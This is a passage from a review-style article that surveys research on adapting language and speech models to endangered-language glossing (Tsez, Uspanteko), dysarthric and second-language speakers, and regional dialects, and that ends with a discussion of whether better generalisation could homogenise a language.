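A linguist could also describe her conventions in a prompt. In *Prompt and circumstance*, Elsner and Liu (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to gloss seven languages one word at a time. Each prompt contained the sentence and its translation, up to three training sentences with the same word, and up to three with a similar word. It also listed the word's most common glosses and any words whose glosses matched part of the translation.

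On Tsez, GPT-4o glossed 75.3% of words correctly, compared with 69.4% for a lookup of each word's most common gloss. On Uspanteko, it scored 65.3%, below the lookup's 69.1%. One reason was that GPT-4o sometimes glossed in English despite prompts to use Spanish, for example writing "woman" 31 times.

GPT-4o also listed two alternatives for each word. At least one of its three suggestions was correct for 76.3% of Uspanteko words, so a linguist choosing among them would often find the correct gloss but would have more to read.

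Elsner and Liu then tried written instructions for a difficult distinction in Tsez. The same verb ending can mark either a past event that the speaker did not witness or a *converb*, a verb form that often links a clause to the main one, as in "having got up, she asked him". They gave GPT-4o up to 32 pairs of training sentences, each pair showing the same verb once with each label, and asked it to write rules for telling the two apart. They then added these rules to the glossing prompts.

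Errors involving converb labels fell by about 11%, from 391 to 346, but overall accuracy on Tsez rose by only 0.6 points, to 75.9%. GPT-4o wrote the rules itself, and at least one was wrong, so a specialist's rules might work better. The model also relied too much on the English translation, which can have a different main verb from the Tsez sentence. These results come from single runs of a 2024 model, and newer models may well follow such rules more reliably.

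However, the prompts and the test sentences came from the same collections. The researchers did not try explaining a second project's labels to a model, although that would be an obvious use for the method.

### New speakers

The most direct way to adapt a speech recogniser to a new speaker is to finetune it on that person's recordings. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026) did this for a German speaker with dysarthria. Without adaptation, Whisper was unusable for this speaker, with a word error rate of 128.4%.

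| Finetuning data | Reading fairy tales | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |

The finetuning data in the table were also readings of fairy tales. Finetuning on 1.4 hours of them exposed the model to the speaker's voice but not to everyday speech, where its error rate was more than twice as high. Finetuning on all the fairy-tale recordings, about 90 hours, reduced the error rate in everyday use to 7.8%.

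LoRA made 15% to 39% more errors than finetuning all the parameters on the same amount of data. Huber and colleagues think LoRA's small added matrices could not capture speech so different from Whisper's training data. They tried only one rank, so a larger one might have helped. The result is still a reason to compare LoRA with full finetuning on glossing, which Ginn and colleagues did not do for Vamale.

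Many people with dysarthria can't record for hours. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to use a few transcribed recordings included in the prompt. They tested it on people who were not in the training data.

| Recordings in the prompt | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.3% |
| Five from other speakers | 18.8% |
| Five from the same speaker | 11.3% |
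| Nineteen from the same speaker | 9.5% |

Adding five recordings of the right speaker to the prompt removed about 31% of the errors the model made with no recordings. Agarwal and colleagues report 40%, but they compare with prompts that contained the wrong speakers, which led to more errors than using no recordings.

Examples can help through the words they contain as well as through the speaker's voice. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2026) separated these effects in *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition*, using recordings of second-language speakers reading English. With four random examples from the same speaker, error rates fell slightly for all six models. When the four examples also shared words with the target sentence, error rates fell by 25% to 30%.

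As with CWoMP's extended lexicon, the test gave the models some help. To find similar examples, the researchers used the correct transcript of the target sentence, which a real user wouldn't have. When they used each model's own first transcript instead, the reduction was at most 23%.

Examples of a speaker's own speech can reduce transcription errors, but not for everyone. When Roll and colleagues gave Phi-4 Multimodal twelve recordings of the same speaker, about 50 seconds in total, the word error rate fell by an average of 1.2 points, or a fifth. It rose slightly for native speakers of Mandarin. For the Spanish speaker with the extreme error rate, it fell from 63.9% to 41.0%, which is still far too high for a usable transcript.

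### New dialects

Mizumoto and colleagues added about 2,500 utterances of Japanese dialect speech to the training data of their speech translation models. These made up less than 0.1% of the total. They trained on one half of the dialect corpus and tested on the other, which had different sentences and mostly different dialects. Robustness, the score on dialect divided by the score on standard Japanese, still rose for most dialects. Even a little dialect speech therefore seems to help with dialects missing from the training data.

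Robustness, the dialect score divided by the standard Japanese score, can rise without better dialect translations. If a model's dialect score stays at 0.22 while its standard score drops from 0.31 to 0.29, its robustness rises from 0.71 to 0.76. Mizumoto and colleagues found that standard scores changed by up to about 0.02 in either direction, so some of the smaller gains in robustness could come from lower standard scores. On average, though, standard scores tended to improve.

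They also finetuned the part of the model that processes sound, which they had previously left unchanged. This raised robustness further, especially for low-scoring dialects such as Tsugaru. But these models also trained for twice as many steps, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

Painter and colleagues trained three small language models on about 20 million tokens of text and transcribed speech from 18 national and regional varieties of English. They then finetuned the models on ordinary instructions and good answers. The table compares the models' scores before and after these two stages on GLUE, which is in standard English, and VALUE, its African American English version.

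| Model | GLUE, before | GLUE, after | VALUE, before | VALUE, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 | 12.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

The gap between standard English and dialect scores shrank for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at the dialect version. Gemma got worse at both versions, and its gap shrank because its standard English score fell further.

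It is also unclear how much the dialect text contributed. All three models' VALUE scores fell immediately after training on it and recovered only during instruction finetuning. Painter and colleagues did not finetune a model on the same instructions without first training it on the dialect text, a comparison that would have shown whether Qwen needed that text.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

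Painter and colleagues wanted models to write dialect and not only understand it, so they finetuned them on answers that Multi-VALUE's rules had rewritten in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Two people per variety compared the output of the Llama version with that of a model finetuned on standard answers. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect version more dialectal in 84% of cases for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English.

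The researchers next tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most of the score came from a program that detects dialect features, and the rest measured whether the answer kept its meaning. The GRPO method produced the most dialect features by the program's count, but people did not consistently find its answers more dialectal than those of the model that was only finetuned. This fits Han's finding with Korean that a score can overstate progress if it counts the same features that shaped the training.

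Scores on tests of understanding barely changed during this last stage, although the models' writing did, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the change. Painter and colleagues asked people which answer was more dialectal, but not whether anyone would say it, and an answer can sound more dialectal without sounding right. For example, one Northern British answer from Qwen mentioned "me core values", which combines a local pronoun with corporate language.

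### Could better generalisation make a language more uniform?

Ginn and Palmer warn that generalisation can homogenise a language, which may particularly affect speakers of its smaller dialects. They don't explain how, but the Uspanteko word for "grandmother", spelled both *tiit'* and *tit'*, suggests one way. The difference may be a transcriber's slip, or it may reflect how different people say the word. If a program always suggests the familiar *tiit'* and a busy linguist accepts it, the other pronunciation disappears from the analysed text. Dictionaries and schoolbooks based on that text would then teach only one form.

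The closest reply is from Painter and colleagues, who argue that speakers should be able to get answers in their own variety. On this view, the problem is that models accept many varieties but write only one, and the solution is more generalisation, not less. This is a good answer for chatbots. People also have less reason to switch to the standard language when a model understands their dialect.

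But it is only a partial answer, because a model that writes in dialect can also make a language more uniform. Painter and colleagues used 30 features to define Northern British English, which varies greatly from town to town, and acknowledge that the rules may introduce stereotypes. If many people read a model's version of their dialect every day, some may start to copy it.

The reply also doesn't help with documentation, where the task is to record what a particular person said. As a simple safeguard, glossing software could keep the original transcription on a separate line that the model can't change.
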